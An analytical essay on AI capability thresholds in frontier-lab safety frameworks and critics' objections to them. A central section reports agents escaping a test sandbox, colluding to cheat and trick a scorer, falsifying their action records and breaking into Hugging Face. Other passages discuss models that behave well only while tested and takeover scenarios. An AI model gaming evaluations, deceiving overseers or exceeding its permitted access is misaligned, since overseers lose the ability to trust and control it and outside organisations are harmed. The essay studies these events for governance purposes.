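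They can also see which disagreements matter. For public access to a model like Mythos Preview, replacing 0.60 with 0.084 in both pathways that use it lowers the total from about $68 billion to about $52 billion, which doesn't change the conclusion. For vetted customers, the total would pass $1 billion if the exposure figures were a little over three times too low. Measuring how often criminals get past identity checks would therefore be more useful for that decision than more cyber-range tests.

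Numbers can also make guesses look like measurements. Someone who wants a particular answer can adjust an exposure figure as easily as they can reinterpret a vague phrase, and most readers won't check the appendix. Anterola and colleagues label their inputs as illustrative, but a company selling a model may be less careful, which is why Koessler and colleagues want regulators to check the estimates.

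Better data would improve the inputs to a harm estimate but could not settle how much harm to accept. Outside AI, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, and most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Jackson and colleagues regard the level of intolerable risk as a question for society rather than statistics, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to answer it. Until regulators set a limit, a company that adopts this method will choose both the limit and the estimate compared with it.

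## The case that danger has no crossing point anyone can see

Karnofsky chooses thresholds by judgement, and Koessler and colleagues would calculate them from expected harm. Both methods assume that a model becomes dangerous at some level of ability that people can identify beforehand. Some critics think no such level exists, because the danger builds up gradually or depends mostly on how people use AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe instead that there is a point of no return, but that tests on weaker models cannot show where it is.

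### Harm that builds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the decisive route, one extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster. In the usual example, a machine told to make paperclips takes over ever more resources and removes the people who might switch it off. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

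Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake video and targeted propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

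A cyber threshold might catch the system behind the attack on the power grids, but not the systems behind the propaganda, surveillance and job losses that made the attack so hard to recover from. None of those systems would look like a threat to civilisation in a test.

Kasirzadeh thinks tipping points exist. She borrows from systems analysis the idea that a structure under growing strain can change abruptly, as glass shatters under pressure. But in her account the structure is society, and its tipping point depends on the condition of its markets, power grids and public institutions as well as on AI. She proposes that separate bodies monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. For the decisive route, she still wants central control over the most advanced development.

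One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks now travel further, but not that recovery would fail. Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting effects. She answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She leaves open what values the critical thresholds should have, so her account does not yet provide a trigger for a response.

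*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without a disaster. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI systems did most of the work, much of the money that lets people influence the economy would go elsewhere.

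Competition would drive the change. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would fall behind one that left those decisions to faster, cheaper AI systems. Governments that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens. The companies that gained could spend their profits influencing policy and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist. People might still grow richer for a time, which would hide their loss of influence.

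No single model in this account has to be dangerous. Each might be slightly better than the last and do exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They want researchers to develop measures of how much influence people have lost. A government could in principle tie a response to such a measure, such as a fall in workers' share of income. But this would be a threshold for society rather than for a model, and it might be crossed only after firms and ministries had come to depend on AI.

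The argument is a forecast about how institutions will behave, with no past case to check it against. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, argues that both assume AI progress continues without interruption. A trigger that halted development because of weapons or cyberattacks would break this assumption, even if it was not designed to prevent disempowerment. But such a trigger would not stop firms from replacing workers with the models they already had.

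### Danger in the use rather than the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a crossing point for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and computing did, and that people will remain able to control it. They apply this argument to thresholds in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, usually defined as the ability to outperform people at a wide variety of tasks.

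They contrast such a milestone with the first nuclear weapon, which had undeniably exploded and immediately affected the world. They expect neither to be true of AI, because no level of capability has particular significance and a new ability affects the world only after people build products around it and change how they work.

They mainly distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on what people allow a system to do. For example, whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, which cannot be learned from a laboratory test of the model.

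They reason similarly about misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing, so they would rather strengthen the defences that phishing emails have to get past. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens writes that they want the main approach to catastrophic risk to be resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. She thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market, but that they overlook how far AI could change what it means to be human.

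Anterola and colleagues' rough cyber estimates support part of this argument, since estimated expected harm was about 200 times higher when the public had access to a model than when only vetted customers did. A company can account for this difference by tying its thresholds to particular kinds of release.

The claim that people will keep AI under close control is harder to accommodate. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can reinforce those reasons. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on oversight to lose out to competitors. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a rise in capability need not be an emergency. But they accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, and they want early warning systems for it.

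### A single decisive attempt

Training adjusts a model's weights until it performs well, but nobody can read the model's aims from those weights. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a very capable model to have aims that only loosely match what its developers wanted. Such a model would have reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering.

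Developers can survive their mistakes and learn from them while models are too weak to defeat humanity, but once a model is strong enough, a mistake is final. Every test takes place before that point, but the methods being tested have to work after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve if something fails in flight.

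More testing does not solve the problem. A test on a weak model shows how it behaves when rebellion would fail. Testing how a model behaves when rebellion would succeed requires giving a sufficiently capable model that opportunity, which creates the risk the test was meant to measure. A model that recognised the test would also have a reason to behave well until it was over. An alert level cannot help much either, because nobody knows how far below the decisive point it lies. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop the development of more capable models worldwide, without waiting for a threshold.

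Whether a decisive point exists may depend on how smoothly AI improves. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. Chess programs, for example, gained a little over five years' worth of progress at once in 2007. The paper suggests that one party could arguably gain a decisive advantage only after a large jump. With smoother progress, several developers would have models of similar strength, and society would see many smaller failures first.

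Yudkowsky and Soares can accept smooth progress, since even slow gains in capability can pass a point at which a mistake becomes fatal. Smaller failures along the way would give developers more to learn from, but the lessons might still not apply to a stronger model. This possibility is both the weakest and the most worrying part of their case, because nobody can prove or disprove it without building the stronger model.

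### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Copies of the models, working as agents that take actions on a computer, escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

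OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. Two days later, agents began to run code on Hugging Face's servers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and only about 5% came from Sol. As of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had not yet reviewed the incident under its Preparedness Framework. It cannot have designated the internal model Critical before the attack, because on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model at that level, and Astra took no part in the break-in.

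The High declaration for Sol did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI requires safeguards against severe harm at that level before release, and this was an internal test. Critical status would have required safeguards during development as well. OpenAI had left its production filters off to measure the most the models could do. This is sensible elicitation, but it means a developer may have to run a model without safeguards to find out whether it needs them.

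It is debatable whether the internal model should have been rated Critical. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, among other things, carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The agents used previously unknown flaws at two companies without human direction. But the definition concerns a model, while about 700 cooperating agents carried out the attack. OpenAI says that by pooling their work, they achieved much more than any one of them might have alone. A test of a single agent could therefore have understated the danger.

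#### Conduct, set-up and capability

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of agents that were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on the agents' transcripts and messages. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents helped each other cheat through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to get the answer to any task.

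The agents went on because they believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Their most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The attack did not improve their scores. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and, in the same passage of reasoning, weighed the goal against that concern. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the internal model, and that the training had rewarded it.

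The test set-up also contributed. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. The agents faced problems that may have had no solution, and they rarely gave up. They could also reach a shared internal service for installing software, which they used to communicate with each other and to get out of the test environment.

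OpenAI had earlier warnings. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw both kinds of activity that month, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not understand what it meant. Engineers rebuilt the service, incidentally wiping the agents' message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed signs and failed to act on them.

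A weaker model with the same persistence might have left notes and searched for answers, but it would probably not have found the flaws that let the models out. An equally able model that respected the limits of its task would not have looked for those flaws. The break-in depended on all of these causes, so it makes little sense to assign each one a percentage.

The comparison between the two models gives some evidence that behaviour mattered a great deal. OpenAI describes the internal model as similar in scale to Sol, and the investigators call it the "highly-persistent internal model". But OpenAI had also described it as more capable, and a share of total activity does not show how likely each agent was to misbehave. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, so the account of the set-up rests mainly on the company's word. The Decoder's *After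 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

Other incidents had a similar mixture of causes. OpenAI attributed two more cases at outside testing organisations to the test configurations combined with the models' growing abilities. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic's policy had contained no cyber threshold since February, so these models had none to cross. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* adds Meta and Google to the list and puts the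 total at hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia, but does not report which thresholds those two companies had declared.

#### What the critics can take from them

Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun to reconstruct it before OpenAI got in touch, which Narayanan and Kapoor can cite as an example of resilience. The escape is harder for them to explain, because the agents obtained internet access even though OpenAI had decided they should have none. A sufficiently capable system may be able to take power that its designers meant to withhold.

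Yudkowsky and Soares can point to agents that studied their evaluator and tried to falsify the record of their actions. A good score from such agents would mean little. But the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and the world survived a serious failure with time to learn from it. OpenAI tightened its safeguards and delayed some training. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she personally considers the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

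The incidents support Kasirzadeh's more general point that small failures can add up unnoticed, though they are little evidence about jobs, voters or the slow loss of human influence. Between 12 May and 11 July, the agents went from a stray note to an attack on another company, and nobody at OpenAI identified a moment when the situation became dangerous.

### The speed-limit reply

A threshold can be useful even if danger does not begin at a particular point. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly less safe than driving at 69, but a limit of 70 is still useful because faster driving is more dangerous, police can measure speed, and drivers know the limit in advance. Governments can also change it as they learn more about accidents. Karnofsky already treats his thresholds as provisional, so proof that danger has no such starting point would not undermine his position.

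AI laws contain similar lines, and the Harvard researchers drew partly on them when they defined a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Setting the number in advance is meant to avoid arguments afterwards about which events count. It does not imply that 49 deaths are acceptable. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, says it is hard to point to an event and declare that a danger "is here", which is a reason to agree on a line beforehand.

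The reply works well against the claim that capability rises smoothly, but less well against the critics' other arguments. A speed limit makes each car safer but does nothing about the combined exhaust of all cars, and gradual disempowerment is closer to exhaust than to a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that a safe speed depends on the road, which is why limits are lower near schools. A capability threshold can reflect such differences only if it also depends on who has access to the model and what the model can reach.

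Yudkowsky and Soares give the most serious answer to the comparison with speed limits. Governments learned where to set speed limits from a long record of accidents that most of the population survived. If the first AI disaster kills everyone, there will be no record to learn from, so the threshold has to be far below any capability level that might be fatal. The comparison also assumes a reliable way to measure capability, and the agents in July were trying to interfere with how they were measured.

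### Where the positions part

Supporters and critics of triggers disagree on four questions, one for each condition.

- Can people describe the danger in advance as something a model can do? Karnofsky thinks they can for a handful of threats, and Yudkowsky and Soares would name the ability to defeat humanity. Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that belongs to no single model, while Narayanan and Kapoor look for it in how people use AI.
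- Does a test show how a model will behave outside the test? METR's original bargain depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can reproduce the conditions that matter, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a capable enough model will show its real behaviour.
- Will a warning come while mistakes are still recoverable? Defenders of alert levels are counting on it. Kasirzadeh expects warnings that nobody adds up in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that whatever people learn from them may fail on the model that counts.
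- Is there a response that would work? Karnofsky wants safeguards, or a pause until they are ready. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into society's defences, Yudkowsky and Soares accept only a worldwide halt, and Kulveit and colleagues know of no adequate plan.

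## Can a harm be written as a capability criterion before the model exists?

Since 2023, AI companies have been writing criteria for models they had not yet built. Writing one requires turning a harm that people fear into a sentence that a tester can apply. This takes six steps: choose a harm, write a scenario, find what stops people from carrying out the scenario today, name the ability that would remove that obstacle, pick a test for the ability, and set a cutoff on the test.

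### Help for a novice, step by step

Biological weapons can illustrate the steps in general terms. The writer first has to decide how much harm matters, and facts about AI can't settle that. OpenAI sets its bar for severe harm at thousands of casualties, while California's SB 53 starts at more than 50. Anterola and colleagues point out that a criterion aimed at mass-casualty attacks will therefore miss some attacks that the law already treats as catastrophic.

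The writer then needs a scenario with an attacker, a target and a weapon. Anterola and colleagues grade attackers from a novice with a basic science education, to someone with a master's degree, to an expert team with a laboratory, to a state programme. For the lower criterion, they pick a novice who wants to use a known agent against civilians. A criterion built on this scenario does not cover a model that helps only experts.

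Several obstacles have stopped such a novice so far. The novice lacks information and hands-on skill, which people learn in a laboratory rather than from books, and also has to get past suppliers' checks and avoid detection. Anterola and colleagues think skill and physical work are still the main obstacles, but they also cite Brent and McKelvey, who argue that current models can already talk users through work that supposedly requires such skill.

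The ability a criterion should name depends on what its writer thinks stops a novice from causing the harm. If the novice lacks an expert adviser, as in Karnofsky's example, the dangerous ability is giving expert advice. If the novice lacks skilled hands, a model that can run laboratory robots is more worrying than one that gives good advice. OpenAI chose the first ability, so a model reaches its High level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which means help they could not have had from the tools available in 2021.

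Nobody can run the ideal trial, so the writer of the criterion has to choose among feasible substitutes. Each one tests only part of the adviser's job, and the tester has to decide which part matters most.

The last step in writing the criterion is to choose a number. Anthropic ran trials that scored laboratory plans written with and without the model, and decided beforehand that a doubling of the score would be its warning signal. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Nothing in the harm scenario explains why 2 would be dangerous and 1.97 would not, and Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals. Anthropic treated its lower biological threshold as crossed for Opus 4 without waiting for a doubling, because it could not rule out the danger.

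Every step requires judgement. Choosing the harm, the scenario and the obstacle requires values and knowledge of attackers and laboratories, both of which people have before the model exists. Naming the ability, the test and the cutoff also requires guessing how a future model will help attackers.

### What the three companies wrote

The table gives the key phrases from OpenAI's second framework, Google DeepMind's framework as Anterola and colleagues reproduce it, and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

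| Hazard | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds |
| Biology, upper level | An expert can develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model does the whole job without people | None | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that limits novel weapons |
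| Cyber, lower level | The model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Cyber, upper level | Zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, or novel attacks from a high-level goal | None | None |
| AI research | High: like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | The model can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress runs at double the normal rate |

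In biology, the three lower levels all roughly mean substantial help for people with little expertise who want a known kind of weapon. The companies don't define how substantial the help must be. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that this vagueness does little harm while models still fail the easy tests. It becomes a problem when models get close to the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the safety report for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

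The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind's cyber level with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's upper biological level with a world that has the best AI models of 2023. If a new model helps a weapons programme exactly as much as the best chatbot of 2023 did, it adds nothing under the 2023 baseline but might add a good deal compared with the tools of 2021.

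The companies have reached different verdicts on their own models. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as over its lower biological threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High that August while saying it had no definitive evidence. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its equivalent level. Because the models differ, it is unclear how much of the difference in verdicts comes from how each company worded its threshold.

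Cyber offers a clearer comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it classified the model as High, added safeguards and opened a programme giving vetted users wider access. Claude Mythos Preview had done better than GPT-5.5 on the 32-step cyber range, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that it met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the model triggered nothing under it. Anthropic limited the release anyway, though its policy did not require it to.

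#### A dispute over three words

In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach High in cyber. The framework calls for protection against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), OpenAI replied that these protections apply only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy.

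Both readings have some support in the text. OpenAI uses the words "in conjunction with" when it describes the risk, but when it lists the required safeguards, it asks for protection against misalignment in any "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. It also classes long-range autonomy as a research category, one of the areas it studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI's defence therefore depended on a second ability for which it had written no criterion.

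*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, notes that cyber is the only category that triggers protection against misaligned models, and raises particular concern about the cyber threshold. A gap in that threshold's wording is therefore a gap in OpenAI's protection against misaligned models in general.

### Why the wording changes

Companies often rewrite their criteria. A company may do so because it has learned something about the danger or because the old criterion had become inconvenient. The change alone may not show which, so it helps to ask what the company knew at the time and whether the new wording is easier or harder for outsiders to apply.

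#### Anthropic's weapon levels

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, described models that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. Later versions set separate levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a level in March 2025 for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The 2026 versions have two levels, which Anthropic's safety reports call CB-1, for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. Nuclear and radiological weapons no longer have their own entry.

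In April 2026, the wording of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help. It said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text.

It did so a month later. A model now reaches CB-2 if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists they would otherwise need. The new wording requires a more capable model. It also covers smaller catastrophes, since damage comparable to COVID-19 now counts.

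Better knowledge partly explains the revision. The new text specifies the team, the budget and the baseline, which leaves assessors less to disagree about, and Anthropic disclosed the problem before changing the text. But Anthropic was selling the models that arguably crossed the old threshold, and it alone decided what that threshold had been meant to cover. The revision would be much easier to accept if outside assessors had agreed beforehand that the literal reading was wrong.

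#### Anthropic's missing cyber line

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic described a model that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and called the exact threshold and safeguards "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, and the July version still lacks it.

Better knowledge of cyber risk is unlikely to explain this. Anthropic's models were improving quickly on the 32-step range, from an average of 11 steps for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. OpenAI was using a cyber threshold by then, so writing one was possible. A fairer defence is that Anthropic reserves its policy for the worst harms, which it now describes as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Karnofsky also thought the case for cyber thresholds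 was weaker than the case for some others. But a company can believe that and still keep a lower threshold with lighter safeguards.

#### Levels that OpenAI removed

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. The second kept only High and Critical, because OpenAI had not used the lower two in its preparedness work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay, concedes that every capable model was at least Medium by then, but argues that the full scale helped readers compare models and see how fast the danger was growing. The old rules also allowed the release of Medium models, so the change gave the public less information but removed no safeguard.

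OpenAI's treatment of autonomy matters more. Its first framework tracked "model autonomy" as one category. The second tracks AI self-improvement but moves long-range autonomy and self-replication to its research categories because their threat models are "not yet sufficiently mature". OpenAI may be honestly admitting what it doesn't know, but it also gave up two commitments while its models were becoming more autonomous. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex followed ten months later.

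OpenAI's second framework words its biology thresholds more clearly than the 2023 text that Karnofsky criticised. The 2023 text covered both an expert developing "a novel threat vector" and a beginner getting improved help in a single criterion, while the second framework gives them separate levels and adds the 2021 baseline.

### How fast is too fast?

AI research differs from weapons because the danger lies in how fast models improve. If models speed up the work of building better models, new abilities may arrive faster than people can test or prepare for them. OpenAI calls a model Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces generational improvements, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI then has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

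Critics object that this sign comes too late. At five times the normal pace, six months bring two and a half years' worth of progress, and the total is larger if the pace rose to five gradually. The superhuman researcher is meant to be the earlier sign, but OpenAI names no test for it, and there is little time to prepare once a model already outdoes the best human researchers.

Anthropic's threshold is two years of normal progress in one year. It sounds far stricter than OpenAI's, but how much stricter depends on what OpenAI means by "several months."

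| Criterion | Speed | Duration | Normal progress it equals | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| OpenAI, if "several" means three | 5 times | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| OpenAI, if "several" means six | 5 times | 6 months | 30 months | 24 months |

Anterola and colleagues derive the equality between the first two rows and use it to argue that the companies' thresholds are compatible. Although the totals are equal, Anthropic's criterion can give earlier warning. It applies when the company observes "or expects" a doubling, so Anthropic need not wait out the year, whereas OpenAI has to see the fivefold pace last. For example, Anterola and colleagues calculated that Mythos Preview's pace was about 2.7 times the trend over 134 days, which is above two but well short of five.

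Crossing Anthropic's line also requires a plausible link to automated research, because more computing power or staff could also double the pace. This protects against false alarms, which are more likely with a factor of two than with five, but it leaves more to the company's judgment. Two edits between April and July 2026 made the line harder to cross. The April wording compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By July, progress had to be double that rate and also double the fastest sustained rate seen without such help. The April wording required a trend that "could lead" to greater acceleration, while the July wording required one that "seems likely to".

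Using the fastest sustained rate makes sense because a short burst of progress could otherwise look like a trend. But only Anthropic can say when AI's help became significant, and so which years count as normal. Up to version 3.0, it compared progress with that of 2018 to 2024. Anterola and colleagues prefer fixed dates because a baseline that rises with recent progress may never show a break, however fast progress becomes.

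Another of Anthropic's revisions is easier to defend. Readers had taken "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" to mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double progress. Anthropic stated in April that it meant progress. In its example, computing power and better methods together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, so a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain in one year.

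From March 2025, Anthropic also had an earlier threshold, one of its two research levels, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, regardless of the threshold. The July policy has no level for entry-level research, though Anthropic says that earlier or more measurable thresholds may be sensible. Because Anthropic kept much of the protection when it dropped the threshold, this change is more consistent with improved knowledge than the removal of the cyber category is.

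A criterion based on the length of task a model can complete would be simpler. Some critics of OpenAI's line suggest halting once a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person about two months. But Anterola and colleagues judged in May 2026 that METR's time horizon was close to the limit of what its tasks could measure, so someone would first have to build much longer tasks.

### Harms that nobody turned into criteria

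Under OpenAI's second framework, a harm gets thresholds only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The first framework had a Critical level of persuasion for models that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the removal of persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would deal with them through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

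Andrew Maynard calls such a harm an orphan risk. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, he compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He finds that four filters determine which risks a company keeps on its own list: whether it can measure them, how severe they are, whether anyone can audit them, and how much managing them would put the company at a disadvantage to competitors. Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped with an earlier version of the paper, which Maynard then rewrote himself.

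Maynard's best evidence came in May 2026, when OpenAI published its governance framework for California and the European Union. The framework included harmful manipulation, though OpenAI called its work on the subject exploratory. Maynard sees little sign that the danger had grown in the meantime, but regulators had begun to influence the list of risks. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

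OpenAI openly uses measurability and severity as filters, since both are on its own list of conditions. Maynard infers that competitive cost is also a filter, but published documents can show that a risk was dropped without showing why. A criterion for persuasion can be written, since Karnofsky proposed a randomised trial for it and Google DeepMind has a manipulation level. OpenAI left persuasion out because of where it had set the bar for severity. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem, but does not think this excuses the company from tracking its own part.

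OpenAI has a better reason for leaving out nuclear weapons. It says nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, and that access to fissile material and special equipment remains a large barrier. It therefore made nuclear and radiological risk a research category and plans to work with the American government to assess it. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might count as impossible to remedy, but it would fail OpenAI's condition on measurement because no test of a single model measures it.

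### Checking old criteria against later models

People could test how well companies write criteria in advance by freezing the wording, waiting for new models, and giving several outside assessors the same evidence about each one. If the assessors disagreed about which models met the criterion, that would show the wording was loose, even if no harm had occurred. A model that did serious harm without meeting the criterion would count as a miss. False alarms would be harder to count, because safeguards might have prevented the harm.

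OpenAI's cyber criteria come closest to such a trial. OpenAI wrote its current Critical wording by April 2025 and could still apply it in August 2026 to Astra, a model that did not exist when OpenAI wrote the criteria. No outside assessor made the decision, so nobody knows whether others would have applied the wording the same way.

The same framework described part of the July break-in fifteen months before it happened. OpenAI warned that autonomous models with High cyber ability might get past its sandboxing, the isolation that keeps a model inside its test environment, and so undermine its control of every other risk. Its description of the harm and the scenario held up well. The next step failed because the protection OpenAI had paired with this danger depended, by OpenAI's own interpretation, on a degree of autonomy it had never defined.

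The Next Web reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is now rewriting the document. If OpenAI scored its next few models against both the old and new wording, outsiders could see whether the revision changed which models crossed a threshold. Anthropic could do the same, since it keeps earlier versions of its own document online.

Such a record would be more informative for some hazards than others. Outsiders can compare cyber criteria with real break-ins, and AI-research criteria with the pace of published results. There have been too few biological attacks for such a comparison, but assessors could still check whether they interpret the criteria the same way, and laboratory trials could show whether a model helps novices as much as the criterion assumes.

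## Can compute or perplexity replace a list of named hazards?

A written criterion covers only harms that somebody has thought of and described. Lawmakers and some researchers have tried to get around this by measuring how capable models are in general and attaching duties to the strongest ones, whatever their specific abilities. They have mostly considered training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

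### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 operations. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10^26, and 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

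*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the Canadian developer Cohere, acknowledges that compute thresholds appeal to regulators because one number applies to every model and outsiders can check it. A developer can also calculate the number before training starts, because it has to reserve its chips in advance. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second pass 10^26 operations in 58 days. Cohere points out that how to count operations is still an open question, but this leaves much less to argue about than whether a model's help to a novice is "meaningful".

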